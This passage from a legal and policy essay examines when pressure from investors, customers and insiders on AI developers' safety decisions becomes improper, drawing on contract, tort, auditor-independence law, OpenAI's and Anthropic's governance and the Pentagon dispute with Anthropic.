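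Even an inexperienced institution may find undue influence hard to prove. The Libyan Investment Authority, a young sovereign wealth fund, paid Goldman Sachs about $1.2 billion in 2008 for trades that became worthless. The fund claimed that its staff had come to rely on the bank as a trusted adviser, and it pointed to lavish hospitality and an internship for the brother of a senior official. In 2016 the High Court in London rejected the claim. The judge found that the relationship had not gone beyond the normal cordial relationship between a bank and a client, and that the internship had not materially influenced the decision to trade.

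The doctrine fits individuals inside a developer better. In *Credit Lyonnais v Burch* (1996), the Court of Appeal released a junior employee from a mortgage on her flat that secured her employer's debts without limit. A young tester who owed their career and immigration status to the chief executive might be just as unable to refuse a request. But the usual remedy is to undo a transaction, so a court could free the tester from an agreement, though it couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The people at risk from the model also couldn't sue on this ground.

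### Persuading someone to break a contract

A different part of private law deals with people who disrupt other people's contracts. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who intentionally and improperly causes another person to break a contract must compensate the party who loses by it. Section 767 gives seven factors for deciding whether the interference was improper:

- the nature of the conduct
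- the motive
- the interests of the person whose contract suffers
- the interests that the person interfering wanted to advance
- society's interest in protecting both freedom of action and contracts
- how directly the conduct caused the interference
- the relations between the parties

Suppose a developer has promised an outside laboratory four weeks of access to a model before release. A reseller that has already advertised the model persuades the developer to cut the laboratory off after two weeks, and the laboratory sues the reseller.

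A court would look first at how the reseller influenced the developer. Lying about the laboratory's competence would count heavily against the reseller. Section 772 protects truthful information, so passing on accurate evidence that the laboratory had leaked a previous model would not count against it. The reseller's wish to keep its launch date is a legitimate interest, but it usually doesn't justify making someone else break a contract. The court would also consider whether the reseller asked for the access to end early. If the reseller only said that it was keen to start selling, the developer chose the breach for itself.

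These factors are useful because they don't reduce impropriety to payment, they separate the means from the motive, and they leave room for honest persuasion. But the Restatement doesn't specify how much weight each one carries, so two reasonable judges could disagree about the same reseller. The American Law Institute came to share this concern, and its newer Restatement, published in 2020, replaced the list for existing contracts with three narrower grounds. The defendant must have wanted to take the benefits of the contract for itself, committed an independent and intentional legal wrong, or acted only to injure the other party. Under the newer version, the reseller would probably escape liability unless it had lied or made an unlawful threat.

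Neither version gives the public much protection. The laboratory can sue because it had a contract, but if the developer pays its fee in full, the laboratory may have little to claim, even if the last two weeks of testing would have revealed a serious danger. A promise in a safety framework is usually not a contract with anyone. Over the $500,000 payment, the developer could sue the investor for causing its head of testing to break their employment contract, but once the board approves the payment, the developer would struggle to show a breach.

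### A rule for auditors

American law already protects auditors, who are in a similar position to safety testers, from some kinds of pressure. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and in 2001 Andersen removed him from work on Enron's accounts after Enron complained about him. Enron collapsed later that year.

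Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 303 forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, to "fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate, or mislead" an independent accountant who is auditing its financial statements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of financial markets, implemented this through Rule 13b2-2.

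To win a case under this part of the rule, the SEC has to show that one of these people acted to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the auditor. It must also show that they knew, or should have known, that the action could make the financial statements materially misleading if it succeeded. It doesn't have to show that the auditor gave in or that anyone offered a payment. The SEC's "should have known" standard is easier to prove than the wording of section 303, which refers to acting "for the purpose of" making the statements misleading. Only the SEC can enforce section 303 in civil cases, so investors who lost money have to rely on other laws.

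The rule also covers pressure on how auditors do their work. Executives may not coerce them into skipping a procedure that professional standards require, or into keeping a problem from the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, its examples of improper conduct included offering future employment, threatening to cancel other contracts and trying to have a partner removed for objecting to the company's accounting. Enron's complaint about Bass would be an obvious case to investigate under the rule.

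The employer's consent is not a defence, because the rule restrains the same people who could give that consent. If the board of a listed company approved a $500,000 payment to its auditor for a clean report, the approval would be evidence against the directors.

The main gap is that the rule doesn't cover outsiders who act on their own. A customer who sends the auditor a false confirmation at a director's request is acting under that director's direction, but an investor who bribes the auditor without telling anyone at the company is not. Other laws may catch the investor. For safety testing, though, outside pressure is a large part of the problem, so a similar rule would have to apply to everyone. It might read:

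> Nobody may bribe, coerce, manipulate or mislead anyone who runs, reviews or reports on a safety test if they know, or should know, that doing so could make the reported result materially misleading.

This would forbid the $500,000 payment whether or not the board approved it. It would also forbid a rival or campaign group from paying a tester to exaggerate a danger. It would still allow a customer to send the testers evidence that a test was badly designed, and allow the testers to change their minds.

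The rule would be harder to apply inside a company. Auditors work for a separate firm, whereas most safety testers have a manager at the developer who can properly tell them which model to examine first and when to finish. The rule would have to let managers set deadlines and move staff between projects, but forbid them from telling testers to skip a required test or threatening their promotions over an unwelcome result. Testers would also need someone to report to outside that chain of command, such as a committee of directors.

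Auditors can also appeal to accounting and auditing standards that their client did not write. "Materially misleading" is much harder to apply to a safety test, because specialists disagree about what many results show and the developer usually chooses the test. A company's own framework can provide some of the missing standards. If it promises four weeks of testing and executives force the team to stop after two, a report that implies four weeks is misleading. But the promise protects very little if the company can shorten the period just before testing begins. A developer would therefore have to fix its standards before testing and disclose any later change in the report, at least until outside bodies set minimum standards.

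A legislature could impose such a rule on everyone, but a developer could adopt much of it without waiting for a law by writing it into employment contracts and agreements with investors and large customers. Those agreements would bind only those who signed them, so they wouldn't cover a trade group or a rival.

Even if the rule worked perfectly, it would protect only the accuracy of the report. Without anyone misleading or coercing a tester, the chief executive could read an honest finding that a model was dangerous and release the model anyway because an investor's $2 billion depended on the launch date.

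## When is an investor's influence on a safety decision improper?

A chief executive who releases a dangerous model to collect $2 billion from an investor may not have lied to anyone, and the investor may only have negotiated a contract. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, lets investors put heavy pressure on companies and leaves it mostly to the directors to resist. Whether the directors should have resisted therefore depends heavily on what they were allowed to consider, and the two companies have different rules about that.

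### Votes, vetoes and threats to sell

A stockholder who doesn't control the company may vote for purely selfish reasons when electing directors. For example, a fund that owns 8% of a developer's shares and wants a model released by March can vote against every director who prefers to wait. The fund doesn't owe an explanation to the other stockholders or to anyone the model might hurt.

Investors can also argue with the board, in private or in an open letter, and they can sell or threaten to sell. Under federal securities law, an investor who learns in confidence that a developer is about to postpone a model can't trade on that news before it is public, if it would matter to other investors. Apart from that limit, an investor can lawfully tell a board "we will sell if you delay", because it is only saying what it will do with its own property.

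A veto is stronger than any of these, and Delaware has recently made vetoes easier to get. Just before the investment bank founded by Ken Moelis went public in 2014, it agreed not to take 18 kinds of action without his written consent, which covered most of what a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that most of these vetoes were invalid, because state law gives the job of managing a company to its board. Within months, the legislature added section 122(18) to the corporation statute, which lets a company promise a stockholder that it won't take specified actions without that stockholder's approval. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Court of Chancery because the pension fund had sued too late, without deciding whether the vetoes had been lawful under the old rules.

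An investor could therefore bargain for the right to approve any delay of more than 60 days. But a company can't enforce a veto that conflicts with its own charter, and directors still owe their usual duties when they decide whether to grant one. In a public benefit corporation, a veto over delays would move part of a safety decision from the directors to the investor. The directors have to balance stockholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects, though this duty to outsiders may be weak. The investor generally has no such duty, unless it has so much power that a court treats it as a controlling stockholder.

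An impatient investor without a veto has less power to threaten the directors of a public benefit corporation than those of an ordinary one, because directors of a public benefit corporation can say openly that they put strangers' safety first. The investor will rarely win a lawsuit over that choice. If the directors give in, the investor will rarely be sued either, because they are supposed to give its returns some weight.

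### Knowingly taking part in a breach

An investor can be liable for aiding and abetting a board's breach of fiduciary duty. Under Delaware law, the person suing has to prove that the directors owed a fiduciary duty and breached it, that the investor knowingly participated, and that the breach caused damage.

Knowing participation is hard to prove. Delaware courts have long held that tough bargaining isn't enough, since a company's directors, not the other party, are supposed to protect it. In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court overturned a judgment of about $400 million against a Canadian energy company that had bought a pipeline business whose executives were too eager to sell. The court held that the buyer was liable only if it actually knew, not merely should have known, that the executives were breaching their duties and that its own part in the breach was wrongful.

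An outsider runs a greater legal risk if it creates or exploits a director's conflict of interest. An investor that puts a release date in a funding contract and holds the developer to it is bargaining. If the investor also promises the chief executive a well-paid post at its own fund once the model is released, it gives the chief executive a private reason to neglect the company's interests, and it can hardly claim not to know about the conflict.

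Even then, someone has to show that the directors breached a duty. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation don't breach one by caring about $2 billion unless a rule requires them to ignore it.

### Forbidding directors to count the money

OpenAI has such a rule. On safety and security issues, directors of its business arm may consider only the mission, not stockholders' "pecuniary interests". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, benefits all of humanity. Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the rule, which is in the business arm's charter. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, turned the business arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because they supervise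 charities. Delaware obtained the same commitment, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The stockholders' financial interest is here an excluded reason, which means directors may not weigh it, no matter who raises it or how. American courts apply the same kind of rule to jurors deciding whether a driver was careless. The jurors may think the driver's insurance matters to what would be fair, but they may not treat it as evidence of carelessness. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that excluding a reason is different from outweighing it. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation can weigh $2 billion against a danger and decide that the danger matters more, but an OpenAI director isn't supposed to consider the $2 billion at all, even if the danger is slight.

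This approach also covers a case in which an investor drops the written condition and only mentions over dinner that it hopes for a spring release. The exchange test fails here because there is no bargain. But if the directors then bring the release forward to keep the investor happy, they have acted on a reason the charter excludes, whether the remark was friendly or menacing. The investor may have done nothing wrong by expressing a hope, so the fault would lie with the directors who acted on it.

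The rule also applies when money favours caution. If delaying a model would raise the share price, directors may not count that either.

OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity doesn't require endless caution, because a model that helps doctors or engineers benefits people sooner if OpenAI releases it sooner. Directors can weigh those benefits against the risk of a disaster, but they can't count the stockholders' profits among the benefits.

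The rule's weak point is that directors can treat money as a means to the mission. Training a model costs billions, so a director could argue that OpenAI can't fulfil its mission without investors, and that keeping them happy therefore serves the mission. A literal reading of the rule may allow this, because the director is considering money only as a way to advance the mission. But directors could justify almost any payment this way. If they may always do so, the rule excludes only the reason that stockholders deserve to be richer, which few directors would put on record. A more useful reading would let directors consider the company's finances when they plan its fundraising, but not when they decide whether a particular model is safe enough.

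### The committee that can stop a release

The memorandum gives the main power over these decisions to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit. The committee has an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, and can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. If an investor persuaded the chief executive to lower a threshold, the committee could therefore still halt the release.

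The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. He can attend the corporation's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. That presumably includes the terms of large investments, so the committee has to disregard those terms when it makes decisions, which is harder than not knowing them. But a chair who knows about a funding deadline is also better placed to notice when someone is rushing a decision to meet it.

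The arrangement also benefits people outside the company, because the attorneys general can object on the public's behalf before anyone has been hurt. Stockholders with a small fraction of a public benefit corporation can't sue over its balancing duty, and neither can outsiders. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's as "all of humanity". Disputes over the California agreement go to a court in San Francisco.

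The committee has used its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee's requests for more data before its final review also caused delays. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the agreements, reported this testimony in September and called it encouraging, but noted that OpenAI had not explained when or why the committee stepped in.

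Two requests are enough to show that the power exists in practice, but not how the committee behaves when a delay is expensive, because a two-day wait for a missing test result and a three-month wait during a funding round would both count as a delay. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee or that it has asked for little.

Not For Private Gain made two criticisms of the rule itself. OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions the rule covers. It would surely cover the release of a model that had failed a test for biological weapons. It is less clear whether it covers a manager's decision to cut testing from four weeks to two, or a sales team's promise to customers of an October launch. If OpenAI treats the launch date as a business matter, directors can weigh stockholders' returns when they set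 it, and the safety question comes up only after everyone has committed to the date. The contract that gives the committee its approval right would help to settle which decisions the rule covers, but OpenAI hasn't published that either.

The other criticism is that the two boards are nearly the same. Bret Taylor, who chairs both, testified that Kolter was the only difference between them, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September it hadn't named one, and the two directors it had added in July sat on both boards and also ran companies that buy from OpenAI. So the same director may have to consider stockholders' returns when the corporation's board discusses prices, and disregard them when it discusses a release. OpenAI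 agreed to train these directors every year in keeping the duties apart. The corporation's own compliance chief and outside lawyers give the training.

The committee's members work part-time, and the campaign found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. Taylor told the court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", although the nonprofit's committee is supposed to be able to overrule the corporation.

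The campaign also cited the summer's break-in at Hugging Face as a reason to doubt that directors were considering only the mission. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 7, three days after the models crashed an internal server, the company resumed its cyber evaluations. These decisions are good evidence of poor judgement. But the rule is about what directors had in mind, and the decisions are only weak evidence that anyone weighed an excluded reason, since people who were in a hurry or underestimated their models would have done the same.

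### Anthropic limits votes instead

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 describes a different way of protecting the company from its investors, which is to restrict their power to replace directors. The directors must consider stockholders' returns when deciding any matter, including safety, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation without OpenAI's extra rule.

Anthropic has five classes of share. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Google and Amazon get Class N shares. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, these carry no general voting rights and usually become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. The seven founders jointly control a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use that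 share, so four founders can outvote all the public stockholders together on those matters.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove most of the board. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, but it can replace directors who refuse to do so. But Class E shares give employees votes on certain special matters, and on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

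An investor could not speed up a release by voting. Google and Amazon can't vote on ordinary matters, and buying every Class A share on the market would bring only 49.9% of the vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the prospectus also warns buyers that Anthropic may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests over the "short, medium or long-term". Someone who buys shares after reading that warning has little ground for complaint if Anthropic postpones a model.

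But Google's and Amazon's influence never came mainly from votes. Nolan (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026. It paid $10 billion at once and made the other $30 billion contingent on milestones. Even without votes, Google can withhold the $30 billion if Anthropic misses the milestones, and Anthropic still buys cloud computing from Google.

The founders' control creates a further difficulty because they are also large investors. Dario Amodei held about 245 million Class A shares, counting some options, at the end of September, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave him with roughly $4 billion, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost him about $200 million. The pledge reduces the conflict of interest a good deal but doesn't remove it, and a founder might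 also care about how much the charities receive.

OpenAI's directors face a strict rule about what they may consider in safety decisions, and outsiders can hardly check whether they follow it. Anthropic's arrangements are much easier to check, because anyone can read who holds which votes, but they leave the directors free to give investors' financial interests whatever weight seems reasonable. A developer could combine the two approaches by giving its financial backers no votes and forbidding its directors to consider the backers' returns in safety decisions.

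### What the shares did on November 30

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

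One price move can't establish that investors reward caution, and this one is especially hard to interpret. If they did, there would be less reason to worry about their influence.

The delay may not have been news. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus had already mentioned, in October, a decision to postpone training a new model "for more than a month". Investors who read it would have allowed for the delay before they bought. They might also have liked other parts of Amodei's essay, including its proposal for a law that would make Anthropic's rivals wait too. And over the weekend there had been rumours, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that the company had found a new way of breaking encryption.

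Index funds were also buying that day, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported. Funds that track those indexes must buy the shares whatever their managers think of the company's safety policy.

Finally, the shares were moving a lot anyway. They touched $73.85 on November 25 and closed 64% higher, at $121.04, on December 3, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), an article on the German site finanzen.net. A 7% move in such a week isn't unusual enough to need a special cause.

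To learn how investors treat caution, someone would have to study many delays at several developers and compare each price change with that of similar companies on the same day. The November rise is slight evidence against the claim that stockholders will always punish a developer that waits. But the delay was short, and Anthropic had released new models earlier in the month. Investors might react very differently if a company held back the product it was about to sell.

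### Five days in November 2023

The best-documented case of investor pressure on an AI developer concerned Sam Altman's position as chief executive of OpenAI. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed him on November 17, 2023, and took him back five days later. Removing a chief executive isn't in itself a safety decision, but it changes who makes safety decisions. Many of the people involved testified under oath at the 2026 trial.

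Four directors voted to dismiss Altman, and none voted against. They relied partly on a report by one of them, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence, according to Piedmont Exedra. Microsoft had by then agreed to three investments totalling $13 billion. It had no seat on the board, but its contracts entitled it to take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning of the dismissal and thought the directors should have called him first.

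Over the weekend Nadella tried to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had decided to leave with Altman. Nadella wanted to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the court. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds said they would go. Loyalty was one motive, but many also had money at stake because they held shares in OpenAI, which was worth more than $80 billion. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that venture capitalists also campaigned for Altman's return.

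Sutskever changed sides, and testified that he had feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. He described the decision to reinstate Altman as "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

Meanwhile Altman was discussing a new board with Microsoft. GeekWire published the names discussed in a November 21 text conversation between Altman, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. One of those executives, Kevin Scott, gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to her and to William Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella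 replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

Nadella denied that Microsoft had pressed the board to restore Altman, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that he acknowledged helping Altman return. Both statements can be true if by pressure he means a demand backed by a threat. Nadella also said that Altman had started the discussion about directors and that the board could have ignored Nadella's views. The messages partly support this account. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, "too risky", and Summers joined the board anyway. But in the same conversation Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with" his proposed board, which suggests that he did not feel free to ignore their opinion.

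The job offer was lawful, and Microsoft had an ordinary business reason to make it: it wanted to keep the people its products depended on. Many of the staff wanted Altman back and might have left without the offer. But it made their threat to leave far more credible, because several hundred people now had jobs to go to.

OpenAI's present rule didn't exist in 2023, but the directors already had no duty to make money for Microsoft. If the rule had applied, directors who reinstated Altman to save Microsoft's $13 billion would have acted on a reason it excludes. Sutskever's reason was that he thought there would soon be no OpenAI left to pursue the mission, which the rule allows directors to consider.

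This exposes a serious gap in the rule. The directors should not have weighed Microsoft's wish to protect its investment, but its offer to employ everyone helped to create a danger to the organisation that they could hardly ignore. A powerful enough investor can in this way turn its financial interest into a reason that directors are allowed to act on. Sutskever may be blameless for yielding to it. It would help if boards asked whether any such emergency would exist without the action of someone who stood to gain, and refused that party anything beyond what the organisation needed to survive. For example, to keep its staff, the board didn't need Microsoft's advice on which directors had worked for Google.

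The vetting of directors therefore seems harder to defend than the job offer. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, told reporters that Nadella vetted directors of a charity despite having a duty to maximise Microsoft's profits, according to California Insider. Toberoff had a case to win, and his phrase "vetted and approved" is stronger than the messages justify. But an investor's wish to keep its competitors' friends off the board has nothing to do with whether a candidate would serve the charity well. The same objection could have been proper if it had rested on the risk that a director with ties to Google would have divided loyalties. Microsoft's own interest made it a poor judge of that risk, though, and a board concerned about divided loyalties would have had to discount Microsoft's preferred candidates too.

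### Why no court decided whether Microsoft did wrong

Musk helped found OpenAI and donated to it in its early years. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit's work into a business. He later accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting them. His lawyers used the messages about directors to show how much influence Microsoft had.

To win against Microsoft, Musk had to show that there was a trust, that OpenAI's leaders had breached it and that Microsoft actually knew of the breach. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial. She found "considerable evidence" on whether Microsoft had "actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported. Her ruling meant only that a reasonable jury might agree with Musk. Microsoft's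 lawyer Russell Cohen told The American Lawyer (2026) that the company's defence was that it had known of no conditions on Musk's donations and had become involved with OpenAI after he left.

The jury never got that far because it found on May 18, 2026, after about two hours, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. According to Exlitem, the verdict form told jurors who reached that conclusion to skip the remaining questions, including those about aiding and abetting. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the verdict was advisory, but that the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

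Microsoft can't fairly cite the result as a finding that it behaved properly, nor can Musk cite the January ruling as a finding that it behaved improperly. Even a full verdict would have been of limited use here, because the claim was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a promise to donors by building a business with Microsoft's money. Nobody asked the jury to decide whether an investor may press a board to reverse a decision about who runs the company. The messages and testimony from the trial are still useful, regardless of who won.

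### Applying the rule to the $2 billion instalment

In the second invented case, an investor will pay the developer $2 billion if it releases a model by March 31, and the board has read the contract. In mid-March, the testers report that they need six more weeks to find out whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.

If the developer has OpenAI's rule, the directors should decide as though the developer already had the $2 billion and couldn't lose it. If they would still release the model in March, because the remaining doubt is small and the model will do a lot of good, the instalment hasn't influenced them and they can collect it. If they would wait, they must wait and lose the money. Releasing in March for the sake of the payment would breach the charter, even if the model later proved harmless.

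The directors will probably reply that $2 billion pays for a great deal of safety research. That argument has some force if the company would collapse without the money, but much less if it would only grow more slowly, which is the usual case. A board that wants to rely on it should have to record in the minutes how much cash the company has, how long that cash would last, and which safety work would stop. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, according to Mowshowitz's account of its prospectus. A developer with that much money could not plausibly say that its mission depended on a single payment of $2 billion.

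The investor's position is different because the rule binds only the directors. Offering money on a condition is hard bargaining, and the investor may expect the testing to finish in time, but its position gets worse as it learns more. If the chief executive tells it in March that the testers want six more weeks and that the directors would wait if not for the money, and it still insists on the date, it knows it is asking the directors to break their own charter. That begins to look like knowing participation in a breach, although a court might still be reluctant to punish a company for enforcing a contract.

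The contract could avoid most of this by extending the deadline by a day for every day of delay that the safety committee requires. The investor would still be protected against ordinary delays, and the committee could ask for six weeks without the company losing anything but time. An investor might pay somewhat less for such a contract. If it refused to sign one at any price, the directors would have reason to suspect that it wanted influence over the committee's decisions.

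When the directors first agreed to the March date, no test had gone wrong, so they may have treated the contract as a financing matter in which they could consider stockholders' returns. But the contract also gave them a $2 billion reason to ignore the testers later. A sensible reading of "safety and security" would include any contract that makes money depend on a release date, so the safety committee would review it before anyone signs.

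A developer organised like Anthropic has no such rule. Its directors could release the model in March partly for the $2 billion without breaching their duty, provided that they are informed, have no conflict of interest and don't reach a conclusion that no sensible person could. Under the excluded-reason test, this is improper only if the company has bound itself in some other way. If it has promised in its safety framework that no model will go on sale before the power-grid tests are complete, the directors may let the money influence which day in May they choose for the launch, but not whether they judge the tests complete.

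## When does a customer's demand become improper pressure?

A customer has no votes, and the directors owe it only what its contract promises. But the customer in the third invented case provides 10% of the developer's revenue, so it can get a meeting with the chief executive. There, it says it will leave unless the developer removes a safeguard. Most people would call that a threat. Whether the threat makes the demand improper depends on whether the developer was entitled to keep what the customer is threatening to take away.

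### Offers, threats and baselines

A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves you worse off than some reference position, which philosophers call the baseline. It is an offer if accepting it leaves you better off than the baseline. A robber who demands your wallet and a baker who demands payment for bread both attach a condition to what they do next. But if the baseline is the position you would be in had you never met them, only refusing the robber leaves you worse off.

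Choosing the baseline is difficult. Robert Nozick, in his 1969 essay "Coercion", suggested the normal or morally expected course of events, and noted that the two can differ. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. Compared with a normal day, that is an offer, but Nozick called it a threat because nobody should be beaten. He also imagined a dealer who usually sells an addict drugs for $20 and now says he will supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. Nozick thought this was a threat too, because the addict expected the usual sale, even though the addict had no right to the drugs. His tentative rule was to use whichever of the two courses the recipient of the proposal would prefer.

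Nozick's rule gives an awkward result for customers. If a company has bought from a developer every month for two years, its purchases are part of the developer's normal course of events, and the developer would certainly prefer them to continue. The company's ultimatum is therefore a threat under the rule, while the same ultimatum from a company that had never bought anything would be an offer.

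In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer examined American court decisions on contracts, confessions, plea bargains and other matters, and found that judges generally required two things before releasing someone from an agreement. The person must have had no acceptable alternative, and the proposal must have been wrongful, which usually meant that it would leave them worse off than they had a right to be. A surgeon who tells a patient to choose between amputation and death leaves no acceptable alternative, but this isn't coercion because the surgeon's proposal isn't wrongful. For a developer facing a customer's demand, the baseline is therefore what it was entitled to if it refused, even if it had come to expect more.

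Critics such as the philosopher David Zimmerman objected that this makes coercion depend on a prior theory of rights, so people who disagree about rights will disagree about who has been coerced. They are correct, but the objection matters less in business than elsewhere because contracts and statutes settle most of what companies owe each other. It still matters a great deal when the statute is in dispute.

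### Economic duress

Judges apply a version of Wertheimer's two conditions when a company asks to undo a deal it signed under commercial pressure. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an improper threat must have left the company no reasonable alternative. Threatening to commit a crime or a tort is improper, and so is threatening in bad faith to break an existing contract.

In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), Loral had a $6 million contract to supply the US Navy with radar sets, and Austin made some of the parts. Partway through, Austin said it would stop deliveries unless Loral paid more for the parts it had already ordered and gave Austin a second order. Loral asked ten other manufacturers, but none could deliver in time, so it gave in. New York's highest court held by four votes to three that Loral could recover the extra money. Austin had made Loral pay extra for parts it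 was already entitled to at the agreed price.

Duress is much harder to show when the threatened act is lawful. Times Travel, a small British travel agency, depended almost entirely on selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines. The airline lawfully cut the agency's ticket allocation by four fifths, then offered a new contract if the agency gave up its claims to unpaid commission. The agency signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that this was not duress. Lawful threats can amount to duress in rare cases, but the airline honestly believed that it didn't owe the commission, and using a strong bargaining position to get better terms isn't enough.

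The American rules make it a little easier to find a threat improper. If the terms are unfair, the Restatement also treats a threat as improper when carrying it out would hurt the other side without significantly benefiting the person who made it. A customer who leaves because a safeguard gets in the way of its work benefits by finding a product that suits it better. A threat to leave is closer to being improper if the customer would gain nothing by leaving and says so.

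### The customer's ultimatum

Suppose the customer in the third case pays month by month and owes the developer nothing after this month. If the developer keeps the safeguard, it loses revenue it had hoped for but had no right to. On Wertheimer's test, the ultimatum isn't coercive, even though losing 10% of revenue may frighten the chief executive.

This is the right result in nearly every case. If customers couldn't refuse to buy, or couldn't say why they were leaving, the developer would be entitled to their money whatever it sold them. Some customers also want more caution. A hospital might refuse to renew its contract unless the developer did more to stop its model from inventing drug doses, and a rule against the first ultimatum would also forbid the hospital's.

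Small changes can make the means improper. Suppose the customer has promised to buy for two more years but says it will stop paying next week. It is now threatening to break a contract, as Austin did, although a court might not find duress because a large developer could sue for the money and carry on. Or suppose the customer says it will tell a newspaper, falsely, that the model leaked its files. The developer is entitled not to be lied about, though a true complaint to the same newspaper would be fair.

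The test is incomplete because it protects only the party receiving the demand. A customer's promise to double its spending in return for the same change would plainly be an offer rather than a threat, yet the board might find it even harder to resist. The people whom the safeguard protects are no better off if the developer drops it for an offer than if it does so under threat. A developer that drops a safeguard against biological weapons to keep a customer has made a bad decision, even though the customer was free to apply the pressure. Whether the developer should give way therefore depends on its own duties and promises, and the customer's freedom to leave has little bearing on the question.

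### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented customer ultimatum to an AI developer came from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would select and attack targets by itself.

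That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. Amodei explained in emails that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the clause.

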